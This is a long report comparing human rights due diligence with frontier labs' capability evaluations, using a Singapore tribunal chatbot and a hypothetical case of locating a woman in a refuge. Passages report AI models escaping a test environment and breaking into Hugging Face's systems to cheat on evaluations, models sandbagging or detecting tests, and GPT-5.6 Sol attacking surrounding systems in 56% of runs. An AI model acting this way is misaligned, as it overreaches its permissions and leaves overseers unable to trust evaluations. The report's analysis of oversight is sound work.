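# Rights-Holder Assessments and Capability Evaluations of AI: What Each Finds and Misses

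## What the two kinds of assessment ask, and what it means to miss a risk

Companies that build large AI models try to find out how dangerous a model is before they release it. Governments, researchers and campaigners also assess the danger, and there are two broadly different approaches. In a capability evaluation, testers examine what a model can do, above all whether it could help someone cause severe harm. In a rights-holder assessment, assessors start from the people a system may affect and work out what happens to them.

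"Rights-holder assessment" is an umbrella term for several practices. Human rights due diligence is the continuing process by which a company identifies, prevents, tracks and accounts for its effects on human rights. A human rights impact assessment is a single study, within that process, of one product, market or decision. In a participatory audit, affected people help choose what to test, run the tests or judge the results. Both rights-holder assessments and capability evaluations can include red-teaming, a deliberate attempt to make a system behave harmfully. Frontier labs (companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train the most capable general-purpose models) rely mainly on capability evaluations to judge a model's safety.

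### One chatbot, two assessors

Singapore's small claims tribunals work without lawyers. *Building LLMs?* (Popken and Raman, 2026) describes how litigants there can get legal information from a chatbot built on a large language model. The chatbot helps people who are unsure how to file their documents and would otherwise have to pay for advice.

A capability evaluator examines the model behind the tribunal chatbot and considers what the worst-intentioned person with access could do with it. The evaluator asks, for example, whether the model could find and exploit unknown vulnerabilities in well-defended software, or guide a novice through making a known pathogen. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, covers four categories of risk: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over the model itself.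 The severe harms it addresses include a material contribution to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The harm to a litigant who loses a claim over a faulty washing machine because the chatbot gave the wrong deadline is far smaller.

A rights assessor starts with the litigant. Popken and Raman argue that the litigant's right of access to justice may suffer if the chatbot gives false information or leaves out something a lawyer would have added. So the assessor asks whether the litigant has anyone to check the answer with, whether the tribunal can reopen a case, and whether the chatbot does worse in some languages than in others, but is unlikely to consider pathogens.

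### Rights-holders, duty-bearers, harm and risk

In this report, a "rights holder" is a person or group whose human rights an AI system may affect. In disputes over AI training data, the term usually means a copyright owner. Kernell and Veiberg (2020), in *Cross-cutting*, part of the Danish Institute for Human Rights' guidance on digital products, say that everyone holds human rights, but focus on those whom a product harms or could harm. They prefer "rightsholder" to "stakeholder" because it implies that these people are entitled to an answer.

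Rights-holders need not be users. Kernell and Veiberg give the example of a state agency that uses an algorithm to speed up its decisions. The agency is the user, and the rights-holders are the people a biased decision hurts. In the tribunal, the opposing party may never open the chatbot but still has to answer whatever it helped to draft.

A duty-bearer is whoever has obligations towards rights-holders. States are the primary duty-bearers because they have legal duties to respect, protect and fulfil human rights. Companies have a responsibility to respect these rights, which the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights set out in 2011 as a non-binding global standard. For the chatbot, the duty-bearers are the Singaporean state, the operator of the service and the developer of the model.

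Harm and risk are harder to define because the two traditions use the words differently. *The Corporate Responsibility to Respect Human Rights* (United Nations, 2012), a guide to those principles, defines an adverse impact as one that occurs when an action removes or reduces a person's ability to enjoy their human rights. An actual impact has happened or is happening, while a potential one may yet happen. Harm can therefore be defined as damage to people, including damage to their enjoyment of a right, and risk as the possibility of harm. Engineers have often used the words more narrowly. According to *Risk of What?* (Fearnley, Cairns, Stoneham et al., 2025), system safety has for decades meant reducing physical harm to people, property and the environment to an acceptable level, and governments and researchers now press for a wider definition.

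In the UN guide, risk means risk to people, as distinct from risk to the company, such as a lawsuit or a bad headline. The guide gives severity more weight than probability. Severity depends on how grave the harm is, how many people it reaches, and whether anyone can put it right, while probability mostly helps a company decide what to deal with first. OpenAI, by contrast, estimates severity and probability together when it decides whether a remaining risk is acceptable.

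Some rights advocates reject the vocabulary of risk altogether. In *Manushya's Statement on the OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, Linis-Dinco objects that calling violations "risks" turns them into probabilities that a company can manage or even accept. This is a fair warning about harm already under way, but it is less helpful before release, when nobody has been harmed yet and assessors can only consider what might happen.

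### Four ways to miss a risk

"The test missed it" can describe different failures. The risk may have been out of scope, or in scope but untested. Someone may have tested for it, but the judge of the results failed to recognise the harm. Or someone may have recognised the harm, but nobody acted on it.

Scope is the easiest to see, because labs publish it. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets five criteria for the risks the company tracks most closely. They must be plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. Bad legal information is plausible and probably measurable, but it is hardly new, and one lost small claim is not severe in OpenAI's sense, so it doesn't meet the criteria. The same update moved persuasion out of the framework, to be handled through rules on model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of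 misuse. A company may therefore still address a risk that one of its assessments leaves out. Scope can also change between versions. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules. Rights advocates complain about scope, and so do some people worried about catastrophe. Zvi Mowshowitz, one of the latter, faulted the company in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* for covering only specific, named, measurable things that might go wrong. Rights assessments have limited scope too. An excellent study of the tribunal chatbot could contain nothing about biological weapons.

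Harmful manipulation shows how a risk can be in scope and still go untested. It is one of the four categories in OpenAI's 2026 framework, yet OpenAI estimates severity and probability only for the other three and describes its approach to manipulation as being at an early stage. This is because it thinks monitoring after release will catch influence operations better than testing a model before release. It may be right, but nobody has an estimate until the monitoring finds something. Rights work has a similar gap in geographic coverage, since a policy can apply worldwide when the tests behind it come from a handful of places. Popken and Raman interviewed LLM companies as well as users, and no company told them it had evaluated harms in numerous countries at once.

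A judge can also see a harm and fail to recognise it. Kernell and Veiberg give the examples of coded hate speech, which a reader without the local language and context will take for ordinary talk, and a recruitment tool that favours men, who would see nothing wrong with it if asked. In the chatbot's case, a grader who knows contract law in general but not the tribunal's procedure might give full marks to a fluent answer that names the wrong form. Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) note in *Reality Check* that evaluators often use one language model to mark another's answers, so the grader may not be a person. A litigant who found the chatbot polite and clear may also have no idea that it was the reason they lost.

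A company can also be warned of a risk and fail to act. Werdmuller (2026), in *AI companies are at risk of making Silicon Valley's harmful mistakes*, recalls Facebook in Myanmar, where Amnesty International holds that the company's algorithms intensified hatred against the Rohingya in the months and years before the atrocities of 2017. By Werdmuller's account, Facebook's teams had at least fifteen warnings and put other work first. Facebook failed to respond to the risk rather than to detect it, so teams with the same priorities would also have set aside another warning, or one produced by a better method.

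It is not always obvious whether a failure was one of recognition or response. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a sealed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to cheat on evaluations. OpenAI later acknowledged that an internal team had noticed an agent from the experiment reaching the internet in May. This was a failure of response if the team understood what it saw and nobody followed up, but a failure of recognition if the team thought it was harmless, and the two need different remedies.

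### Three ingredients of a rights-holder assessment

People who favour rights-holder assessments tend to credit them with a longer list of harms, knowledge of the setting of use, and the judgement of affected people. Because these often occur together, it is easy to treat evidence for one as evidence for all three.

The longer list takes the least work to produce. An expert can go through the Universal Declaration of Human Rights article by article and consider how a chatbot might interfere with each right. That would put access to justice on the list within a few hours, without anyone speaking to a litigant. So when a rights-holder assessment finds harms that a lab's framework leaves out, the longer list may be the only reason.

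Learning about the setting takes more work. Schwartz and colleagues distinguish first-order effects, a system's immediate outputs, from second-order effects, the longer-term outcomes of people using it. The chatbot's statement of the filing rule is a first-order effect, and a tester can check from a desk whether it is correct. Litigants losing good claims because of the chatbot would be a second-order effect, and whether that happens depends on how the tribunal works, what other help is available, and whether people check what they read. *A Human Rights Assessment of the Generative AI Value Chain*, by the consultancy BSR, says that the organisations that deploy a system decide where and how it is used, and that those decisions can create risks that depend on context. The model's developer may never learn of these risks.

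Popken and Raman's study is good evidence for this second ingredient. They interviewed 56 experts and professionals in 24 countries and found that practitioners in the Global South tended to use language models more ambitiously than those in the North, often to fill gaps where lawyers, teachers or journalists were scarce. The same wrong answer does more damage where nobody is available to correct it. A benchmark score would not have revealed this. The interviews do not fully support Popken and Raman's conclusion that "only people can describe their impacts in practice", at least for the tribunal, because the experts and professionals they spoke to gave informed testimony about litigants rather than the litigants' own judgement.

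Kernell and Veiberg treat rights-holders' own views as essential to deciding how severe an impact is. They allow for proxies, people who speak for a group without belonging to it, where direct contact would be dangerous or impossible, but they are wary of them. A family member, for example, may see a digital product as harmful to a disabled relative who thinks it is wonderful. Writers for Tech Policy Press raise a related problem with the community forums that Meta ran with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, in which thousands of participants from around the world gave opinions on questions such as whether users should have romantic relationships with chatbots. They grant that the scale is impressive, but say that the views of people with little at stake can dilute the concerns of those most affected.

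All this makes it plausible that affected people judge differently from experts. To show that their judgement adds something, a researcher would have to give experts the same list of harms and facts about the setting, then check whether affected people still found anything the experts missed.

### The dispute in autumn 2026

People inside AI labs issued a series of warnings in September 2026. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called for "extreme caution" and expected progress to continue into recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems drive their own development. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that companies must pace frontier AI development because misaligned systems could do catastrophic damage.

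In *Who Is AI Risk For?* (23 September 2026), Domino and Weedon object that much of the discussion treats risk as an objective property of models, although people chose which risks to name, measure and address. They do not say that the catastrophic risks are imaginary. They argue that treating risk this way leaves managing it to the labs and the technical experts who evaluate it, favours technical remedies, and makes rights, accountability and redress for those harmed secondary. They add that companies' published lists of risks shape what everyone else regards as a risk.

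The Hugging Face breach is one of their two main examples. News coverage described a "rogue" agent and "out-of-control AI". The independent investigators placed governance outside their scope, but their report described several human decisions about design and configuration that contributed to the breach. The other example is Anthropic's release of two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in June. The company suspended access after a US export control directive. Officials cited a possible way round the safeguards on offensive cyber capabilities. Anthropic disputed this, and the government later lifted the restrictions. Discussion centred on capabilities and risk thresholds, although the government had given no clear process or standard of evidence for its decision.

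The labs make their case in their own policy documents, not in reply to this essay. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, argues that AI is moving far faster than political institutions. Axios reported in June, in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), that he wants mandatory testing for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. *On Danger, Risk, and the Space Between* (Parra-Orlandoni, 2026) shows how Anthropic turns these catastrophic threats into requirements for testing, disclosure, independent evaluation and enforcement. The reasoning behind such tests is strong where it applies. Nobody can interview the victims of an attack that has not happened, and if the harm would be sudden or irreversible, reports would come too late. A technical tester can also investigate before release whether a model can help a novice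 make a pathogen, which a litigant in Singapore cannot do.

Domino and Weedon are most convincing when they argue that assessment involves choices. Somebody chose fifty deaths as a threshold, and legislators influenced that choice, since OpenAI wrote the framework to meet Californian and European law. Domino and Weedon are less convincing if they mean that labs look only at the model. OpenAI's framework also draws on market analysis, monitoring after release and investigations of incidents, and Pachocki wrote that technical solutions would not be enough and that "broader interventions are required". But these measures still aim to prevent severe harm, and they do not give the litigant anywhere to complain.

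The argument also does not divide neatly into labs and critics. A paper by Allison-Hope, Kelley and colleagues recommends established human rights standards and meaningful engagement with stakeholders, and four of its five authors list Google as their affiliation. MAP-AI, a project of an Indian law university's research centre and the Global Network Initiative, published an open letter on 2 October with 80 endorsers from civil society, academia and technology. In it, MAP-AI welcomed the labs' warnings and asked that they reinforce, rather than displace, attention to harms that researchers and journalists had documented for years, including biased outputs, surveillance and the exploitation of data workers.

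## How capability evaluations and expert red-teaming work

A frontier safety framework is a lab's published policy tying what a model can do to the safeguards it needs and to decisions about release. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that have since published one. The details differ, but most of the companies first choose a severe harm, work out how a model could cause it, and identify the capability the model would need. Then they test for that capability and, if the model has it, add safeguards or hold back the release.

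### From a feared harm to a release decision

For a harm such as an attack with a biological weapon, the lab writes a threat model that describes who might attempt the attack, what stops them today, and which of those obstacles an AI model could remove. A beginner can look up published facts but has no expert to ask when something goes wrong, so a model that can fill the expert's role is more worrying than one that only repeats published facts. OpenAI grades biological risk on this basis, placing help with gathering public information in its lowest tier and help that would let a novice create a known threat in the next tier up.

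Developers derive capability thresholds from threat models. In Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a "critical capability level" is the smallest set of capabilities a model would need to cause severe harm along one of the main foreseeable paths. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a threshold for models that could significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to obtain and use a chemical or biological weapon. A higher threshold covers models that could replace the few hundred specialists whose scarcity now holds back the development of entirely new weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19.

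Other thresholds are harder to test. Anthropic will consider its threshold for automated AI research met if its models could replace its whole research staff at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible cause. Testing a model on its own could not establish that progress had doubled in speed.

Next, testers try to draw out the model's best performance, a step they call elicitation. They give the model tools, extra computing time and software for working through long tasks, because users will do the same after release and some will be better at it. OpenAI therefore treats the result of a single round as a lower bound on what the model can do. Google sets alert thresholds that a model should cross before it reaches the critical level.

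OpenAI begins with automated tests that are easy to repeat. A poor score can help rule out a dangerous capability, but a good score doesn't prove that the model has it, so the company also looks at expert red-teaming and slower outside studies. It has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a capability threshold when it could not rule that out.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) illustrates the whole sequence. A model reaches the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. Astra got a perfect score on a benchmark of known flaws. Because the model might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws and had experts test the model on hardened software. It concluded that Astra had crossed the threshold, delayed parts of the model's development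 and release for several weeks, and strengthened the safeguards. In tests of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

The threshold changed what OpenAI did, but OpenAI also judged whether the remaining risk was low enough.

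### Uplift studies

A model that explains how a toxin works adds little danger if the same explanation is in the library. Evaluators therefore try to measure uplift: how much more harm a person can do with the model than with ordinary tools. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose a ratio:

$$U = \frac{\text{HAI}}{\text{H}}$$

Here HAI is people's performance with the model and H is their performance without it. Uplift is HAI divided by H, so if novices average 10 points out of 100 with a search engine and 50 with the model, the uplift is 5. If they score zero unaided, the uplift is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues would treat as a warning that the model has made a new kind of attacker possible.

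The uplift ratio should be reported with the raw scores. An increase from 1 successful novice in 100 to 5 is the same fivefold uplift as an increase from 15 to 75, but the second is much worse.

Vaccaro and colleagues want every study to compare at least three conditions: people working with conventional tools, the model working alone, and people working with the model. Testing the model alone shows whether the participants contributed anything or just passed on its answers. They also want samples large enough to give a 95% chance of detecting the smallest uplift that would matter for safety, such as a fivefold one, because missing a real danger does more harm than a false alarm. They say existing studies, including those by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, fall well short because samples are too small, some lack control groups, and the methods vary too much for anyone to compare the results.

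Researchers cannot ethically ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they use harmless proxy tasks that require similar skills. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest checking that a proxy predicts performance on other, similar tasks, and give an $R^2$ above 0.25 on new data as an example. At that threshold, the proxy accounts for about a quarter of the variation in results, which is better than guessing but weak support for a conclusion about building a weapon.

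A lot also depends on what counts as "without the model". OpenAI compares novices with people who have the tools of 2021. The fixed date keeps the measured risk from shrinking as people get used to stronger AI. When Google decides whether the risk left after safeguards is acceptable, it considers what other public models can do, and reasons that its own release adds little risk if those models are equally capable and poorly protected. This may well be true of any one release, but it becomes a problem when each lab can use the others' models to justify releasing its own.

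The participants in an uplift study stand in for attackers. No one represents the victims, and this purpose doesn't require it, because no one disputes that a pandemic would harm people.

### Expert red-teaming

An uplift study can take months, and new models arrive faster than that. Red-teaming is quicker. Labs use their own staff, outside specialists and automated attackers to probe a model before release.

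Labs choose these testers mainly for technical skill. Vaccaro and colleagues describe how Google asked specialists to judge an earlier model's answers to 50 adversarial questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A layperson could not have told which answers were accurate. Anthropic also runs bug bounties, which reward people for finding jailbreaks, so those testers are judged by whether their attacks work. Fewer people can test for nuclear weapons risks, which OpenAI says nobody can study fully outside a classified setting. Governments also do some testing themselves. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the AI Security Institute, a British government body, draws on its research on more than 30 frontier systems in areas including cyber, chemistry and biology.

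Anthropic is unusually explicit about who should review its Risk Reports, the assessments of its models that it publishes every three to six months. Outside reviewers need significant experience evaluating dangerous capabilities, good reasons to be candid, and no financial interest in the company or close personal ties to its staff. These criteria are sensible for judging whether a test of weapons-related capabilities was sound, but they would exclude nearly everyone participatory red-teaming tries to recruit, namely people who have experienced a system's effects firsthand.

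Red-teaming shows that a model can produce something dangerous, but usually not how much the danger matters. Vaccaro and colleagues complain that testers tend to stop as soon as the model produces harmful text. Testers rarely find out whether a user could act on the text or could have got just as far with a search engine. The public often sees only a few lines about the testing in a system card, the document a lab publishes about a model at release.

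### When a model recognises the test

These methods all assume that a model behaves roughly the same under test as it does elsewhere. That assumption is becoming less safe, because models can "sandbag", or deliberately underperform, and some can tell that they are being evaluated. Google now has a threshold for stealth and situational awareness, meaning a model's grasp of its own circumstances. Anthropic will not guarantee that it will keep meeting its own standard for misaligned systems, because the technology "may increasingly have the ability to detect and manipulate testing". The AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, based partly on 25 expert interviews, examines how advances in capabilities could weaken oversight, including audits before deployment.

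In a test of capability, a model that recognises it is being tested might do worse than it could. In a test of propensity (what a model tends to do when it has a choice), it might behave better than it would in real use. OpenAI tested Astra's propensity to cheat by giving it very hard or impossible tasks and a tempting opportunity to attack the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of runs without production safeguards, and Astra never did. Better training may explain the whole difference, but a model that spotted the trap would also have scored zero. OpenAI has added monitoring that can stop unauthorised actions while the model is in use, which is a reasonable precaution if test results can mislead.

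### Which harms have a threshold

The three largest labs' 2026 frameworks overlap a good deal, though less than one might expect.

| Harm | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Two thresholds | Three tiers | Critical and lower "tracked" levels |
| Cyberattack | No separate threshold | Three tiers | Critical level |
| Automated AI research | Threshold | Tiers, within loss of control | Critical levels |
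| Loss of control or misalignment | Threshold | Three tiers, mostly exploratory | "Tracked" level for stealth |
| Harmful manipulation | None | Named, but still exploratory | Critical level |
| Bias, child safety, self-harm | None | None | None |

OpenAI's column describes its *Frontier Governance Framework*. The company says its older Preparedness Framework, which contains the threshold that Astra crossed, remains the foundation.

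Smaller developers have included less severe harms. Cohere names illegal discrimination as a harmful output, and NVIDIA lists unlawful discrimination at scale. But METR found capability thresholds in only nine of the twelve policies, and neither Cohere's nor NVIDIA's was among them. A company can therefore list discrimination as a harm without saying what result would stop a release.

The best systematic comparison of these frameworks, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), predates the 2026 rewrites. It scored twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practice in the group for every criterion would have scored 54%. The scores cover written commitments,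 and a lab may do more or less than it writes down. Still, the frameworks scored badly on criteria from safety engineering, the tradition they belong to, rather than from human rights.

Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for risks they had not already thought of, and all scored below 25% on saying how much risk they would tolerate. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that five leading companies had since published fuller frameworks, but that these sometimes still lacked quantitative thresholds, independent audits or clarity about who decides.

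Affected people have little part in choosing the risks. OpenAI says it may draw on academics, independent experts, industry bodies and governments. Google mentions internal expertise and external research, and may engage governments and other outside actors where appropriate. OpenAI accepts user complaints and support tickets as possible signs of a safety incident, so some people can report harm after release. But they have no say in what counts as severe, and this reporting route doesn't help someone who has never used the product and doesn't know that it played a part in the harm.

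### A grave harm that drops out

In a hypothetical case, a woman has left a violent partner and moved to a refuge whose address is secret. He uses an AI model to work out where she is from some photographs and her friends' social media posts. Over a year this happens to several dozen women in one country, and a few of the men kill the women they find.

A lab would first have to decide which domain the case belongs to. It involves no weapon of mass destruction, and no cyberattack if the posts were public. The model has done what its user asked, so nobody has lost control of it. Harmful manipulation doesn't fit either, because OpenAI and Google use the term for distorting people's behaviour or causing harm on a large scale through manipulation. The case would therefore mostly fall outside the lab's evaluations.

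If someone at the lab insisted on carrying on, the threat model would be easy to write, since there is a malicious user, an obstacle (he doesn't know the address) and a model that removes it. The case would next fail on severity. Anthropic reserves "catastrophic" for the worst potential harms, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. OpenAI's figures of 50 deaths or $1 billion are less restrictive, because they illustrate severe harm without ruling out anything smaller. But they apply to a single incident, and each of these killings is a separate incident, so even more than 50 deaths a year would not meet them.

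Without a threshold for finding people, nobody has a reason under the framework to elicit the model's best performance at that task. Researchers could measure it by hiding the locations of consenting volunteers and comparing how many of them participants found with and without the model. The obstacle is the earlier choice of which harms to test for.

At the last step, if a model reaches none of the thresholds, Google deems it acceptable for further development and deployment under the framework. This makes sense for the severe risks the framework covers, but a model can pass without anyone having considered the woman in the refuge.

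For harms below the catastrophic level, Anthropic points to its Usage Policy and its research on societal impacts, and Google points to its wider responsibility practices. Labs also test for bias, child safety and responses to people at risk of self-harm, and often publish the results in system cards. Those tests can lead to changes in a model, but they aren't part of the frameworks, where a lab states in advance which result will trigger which safeguard and outsiders can hold it to that commitment.

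The case also shows whose harm the frameworks are built to count. In these frameworks, the danger comes from a malicious user or the model itself, and the victims are an anonymous public whose harm is measured by the number of people affected or the size of their losses. Treating victims as anonymous suits a threat like a pandemic, which could kill anyone, but it works badly for a small group whose danger depends on who they are and who is looking for them.

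### Why labs keep the scope narrow

Anthropic says that catastrophic risks are not the only ones it considers important, but it wants its policy to focus on the central measures against them rather than cover every obligation the company has. Google DeepMind (2025) similarly reasons that the most critical threats warrant the most rigorous governance. Stelling and colleagues, though critical, accept that labs may not be able to learn from accidents as aviation did.

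There is also a practical argument that a threshold for stopping a release works best when few harms can trigger it and everyone knows what happens next. If any of 200 harms could stop a release, and many of them were hard to measure, staff would soon be negotiating exceptions, and they might start doing the same with the rule about biological weapons.

This would be more persuasive if the stopping rules were firmer. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Since February 2026 the company has separated what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, arguing that a careful lab that paused alone might only hand the lead to careless ones. It still promises to delay if it is clearly ahead. OpenAI has also loosened its rule. It previously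 said it would release no model above "medium risk", but it can now release a more dangerous one with sufficient safeguards, Fortune (2025) reported. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like a pause. They also warned that measuring risk against competitors' models could let standards slip across the industry.

In its latest version, from April 2026, Google introduced tracked capability levels for harms that are "significant" rather than severe, with proportionate safeguards. This suggests that focus doesn't require a single cut-off. So far Google has used these levels only for weapons of mass destruction, AI research and misalignment. A lab could also use them for harms to small groups, but it would have to choose those harms carefully and find a way to measure them.

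### How the law fixes the scope

According to GovAI, the companies' frontier frameworks served as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union. The companies chose which risks to cover, legislators built on those choices, and the companies now write their frameworks to meet the resulting rules.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it. As METR quotes the text, the framework must cover the thresholds a developer uses to assess whether a model has "capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk". The law's definition of catastrophic risk uses the same figures as OpenAI's, but counts serious injuries as well as deaths. The harm must also come from expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human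 oversight, or the model's escape from its developer's or user's control. The refuge case falls below the figures and involves none of these causes.

Stelling and colleagues note that a developer can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework. This gives the published promises some force, but it may also discourage labs from promising anything about lesser harms, since this law does not penalize them for leaving those harms out.

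New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach. From 1 January 2027, it will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

European law allows for a wider range of risks. The EU AI Act defines systemic risk to include serious negative effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models can show that they comply by signing a Code of Practice, which tells them to consider risks to fundamental rights when they identify systemic risks. Their assessments can therefore include discrimination and loss of privacy. But the Code names only four risks that every signatory must assess, the same four as in OpenAI's framework: weapons of mass destruction, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

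A rights harm outside those four must first qualify as a systemic risk. The risk must be specific to the high-impact capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant effect on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale. For each systemic risk it identifies, the developer must then set measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. The Code does not forbid a signatory from trying to argue that models that locate people in hiding pose a systemic risk.

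## How human rights due diligence assesses an AI system

Human rights due diligence begins with the people a system could harm, so an assessor would have a good chance of noticing the woman in the refuge. But the method offers little help in measuring how well a model can find her. The procedure comes from the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which John Ruggie developed for the UN over six years and the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. The principles cover companies of every size and sector, so an AI developer has much the same responsibility as a mining company or a clothing manufacturer. According to the principles, the purpose of an assessment is to understand "the specific impacts on specific people, given a specific context of ...".

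### From a list of people to a remedy

Suppose the operator of the small claims chatbot in Singapore carries out due diligence. It first maps which model the service runs on, which languages it handles, and who keeps the legal information up to date. Then it lists the people the service may affect, including litigants, opposing parties and, less obviously, people who can't use a chatbot and may get less help from staff once the tribunal has one. BSR's *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Impact Assessment* (2025), a guide for company staff who work on responsible AI, offers four prompts for finding vulnerable groups: discriminatory laws, discriminatory customs, circumstances such as poverty or disability, and "hidden groups", who may need to stay out of sight and so don't speak up. The woman in the refuge belongs to a hidden group.

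The assessor then lists the rights at stake. BSR starts from all internationally recognised human rights and narrows them down, because a ready-made list of AI risks leaves more room for the assessors' own cultural and professional biases. It also advises looking for harms that lead to other harms. In its example, a chatbot reveals someone's personal data, which harms their privacy, and another person then uses the data to find and attack them.

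The next step is consultation. The UN wants companies to talk directly to the people they may affect, taking language and other barriers into account. Where that isn't possible, companies can consult independent experts, human rights defenders and others from civil society. Direct consultation should be possible for the chatbot, since the tribunal knows who its litigants are.

Once the company has ranked the harms, it has to act, and how the UN expects it to act depends on its involvement. A company that causes a harm should stop doing so. One that contributes to a harm should stop contributing and use its leverage, meaning its power to change what others do, to reduce the harm that remains. If a company's product is only "directly linked" to a harm through a business relationship, the company should use whatever leverage it has, and consider ending the relationship if it has none and can't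 get any.

An operator that typed the wrong deadline into the chatbot's instructions caused the litigant's loss. If the model made the deadline up, it is less clear whether the developer caused the loss, contributed to it or was only linked to it. The distinction matters because the UN expects companies to help remedy harms they caused or contributed to, but not harms they are only linked to. BSR counts enabling someone else to cause harm as contributing, but developers have a reason to prefer a narrower definition, since it would leave them fewer harms to remedy.

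The company should then track whether its response worked, using both numbers and the views of the people affected. In its 2012 guide to the principles, the United Nations warns against relying on complaint figures alone. Complaints may fall because the company fixed the problem, or because people have given up on the complaints process. The company should also report its response in enough detail for outsiders to judge whether it was adequate.

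Remedy can mean an apology, compensation, or restoring what someone lost. Reopening the case would help the litigant more than a voucher. The UN asks companies to set up or join a complaints process that people can use without first alleging a human rights abuse. Because several companies are involved in providing one chatbot, BSR recommends a single point of contact, so that the litigant isn't passed from one company to the next.

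### One study, or a process that continues

A human rights impact assessment is only one step of due diligence. BSR usually conducts one in seven stages, from defining the scope to recommending action. BSR also distinguishes a "human rights assessment" from a "human rights *impact* assessment", which people in the field generally expect to go deeper and include direct contact with those affected. Companies don't always keep to this distinction, so it is worth checking whom the assessors spoke to.

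The UN wants companies to repeat the assessment before a new activity, before major decisions such as a product launch, when circumstances change, and periodically in between. Replacing the model behind the tribunal's chatbot would be a major decision, even if the screen looked the same to litigants. The tribunal might also shorten its filing period, which would make a previously correct answer wrong even though the software hadn't changed. A company that assessed the chatbot only once, before launch, would miss this even if that assessment was good.

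### Why severity comes before likelihood

Ordinary risk assessment combines how bad an event would be with how probable it is, often by multiplying the two:

$$\text{risk} = \text{severity} \times \text{likelihood}$$

Weighing a harm's likelihood against its severity suits a company assessing its own losses, because the company bears both the rare large losses and the common small ones. Human rights harms fall on different people, so saving thousands of litigants an afternoon does nothing for one person who dies. Under the UN guide, therefore, low probability alone can't justify giving a severe harm lower priority. A company that wants to delay acting on a harm must consider whether it could still remedy it later, and money counts as a remedy only to the extent that it restores people to where they were. Delay can itself make a harm permanent. For example, unfairly dismissed workers who wait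 too long to get their jobs back may have moved away to find other work.

There is also the practical reason that nobody has good figures for how often a new chatbot will cause a rare harm. BSR concedes that calculating the probability can be impossible.

BSR's guide includes sample five-point scales. The following example uses them with invented harms, scores and numbers. Suppose 10,000 people use the tribunal chatbot in a year. It might link to an outdated form, so that 8,000 of them have to resubmit their claims. It might misstate the filing deadline in one language, so that 300 lose good claims. Or it might copy an opposing party's home address, which the tribunal had agreed to withhold, into a document for a claimant who has threatened that party. This could lead to attacks on two people, neither of whom has ever used the chatbot.

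| Possible harm | Scope | Scale | Remediability | Severity (total) | Likelihood | Users harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-date form | 4 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 5 | 8,000 |
| Wrong deadline | 2 | 3 | 4 | 9 | 3 | 300 |
| Exposed address | 1 | 5 | 5 | 11 | 1 | 0 |

Scope is how many people the harm affects, and scale is how serious it is for each of them. The worst rating on every criterion is 5, so a 5 for remediability means the harm cannot be remedied. A likelihood rating of 1 means a chance of 10% or less.

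If the operator ranks the harms by the number of users affected, the form comes first and the exposed address comes last with zero, because the people it harms aren't users. Multiplying severity by likelihood produces the same order, with scores of 30, 27 and 11. Ranking by severity reverses the order, putting the address first.

BSR writes "salience", its term for overall priority, as severity plus likelihood. Adding the scores gives 12 for the address, 12 for the deadline and 11 for the form, which doesn't help an operator decide what to fix this week. BSR probably doesn't mean the plus sign literally, since it describes assessment as more of an art than a science and doesn't want scores to constrain professional judgement.

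Even the severity total is flawed, because adding the scores lets a low score on one criterion offset a high score on another. Under the UN guide, a harm can be severe on one criterion alone. The attacks score 1 for scope because they reach only two people, and their total of 11 is the same as for a harm that reaches every user (5) but is only moderately grave (3) and possibly fixable (3). An assessor who followed the UN guide would address the attacks first, without totaling the scores.

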